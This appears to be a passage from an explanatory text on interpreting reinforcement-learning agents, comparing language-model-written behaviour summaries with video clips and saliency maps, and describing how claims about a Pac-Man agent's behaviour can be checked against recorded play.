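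Text is easy to read even when it is wrong or uninformative. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people liked a sentence about the agent's next action, but it barely helped them identify the agent's goal. Sieusahai and Guzdial cite earlier findings that even inaccurate explanations make people trust an agent more. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about how people play Pac-Man, so it might write that an agent avoids ghosts based on how good players behave rather than on what the agent does.

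A longer summary is more likely to contain an error. If each of ten statements has an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole summary is correct only about 60% of the time. The reader can't tell from the text which statement is false, whereas a person watching a clip at least sees something the agent really did.

A program can check some statements in a written summary against recorded play. To test "the agent turns away from ghosts unless they are blue", it can count how often the agent moves towards ghosts of each colour within a set distance. Testing a statement about reasons, such as "it turns away because it wants to survive", requires an experiment on the agent. Written summaries reduce the time the analyst spends looking at images, but leave most of the work of checking claims.

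A language model could also read the saliency maps in place of the analyst. Rachum and colleagues have proposed a benchmark in which an AI coding agent repairs faulty agents, which would test something close to this.
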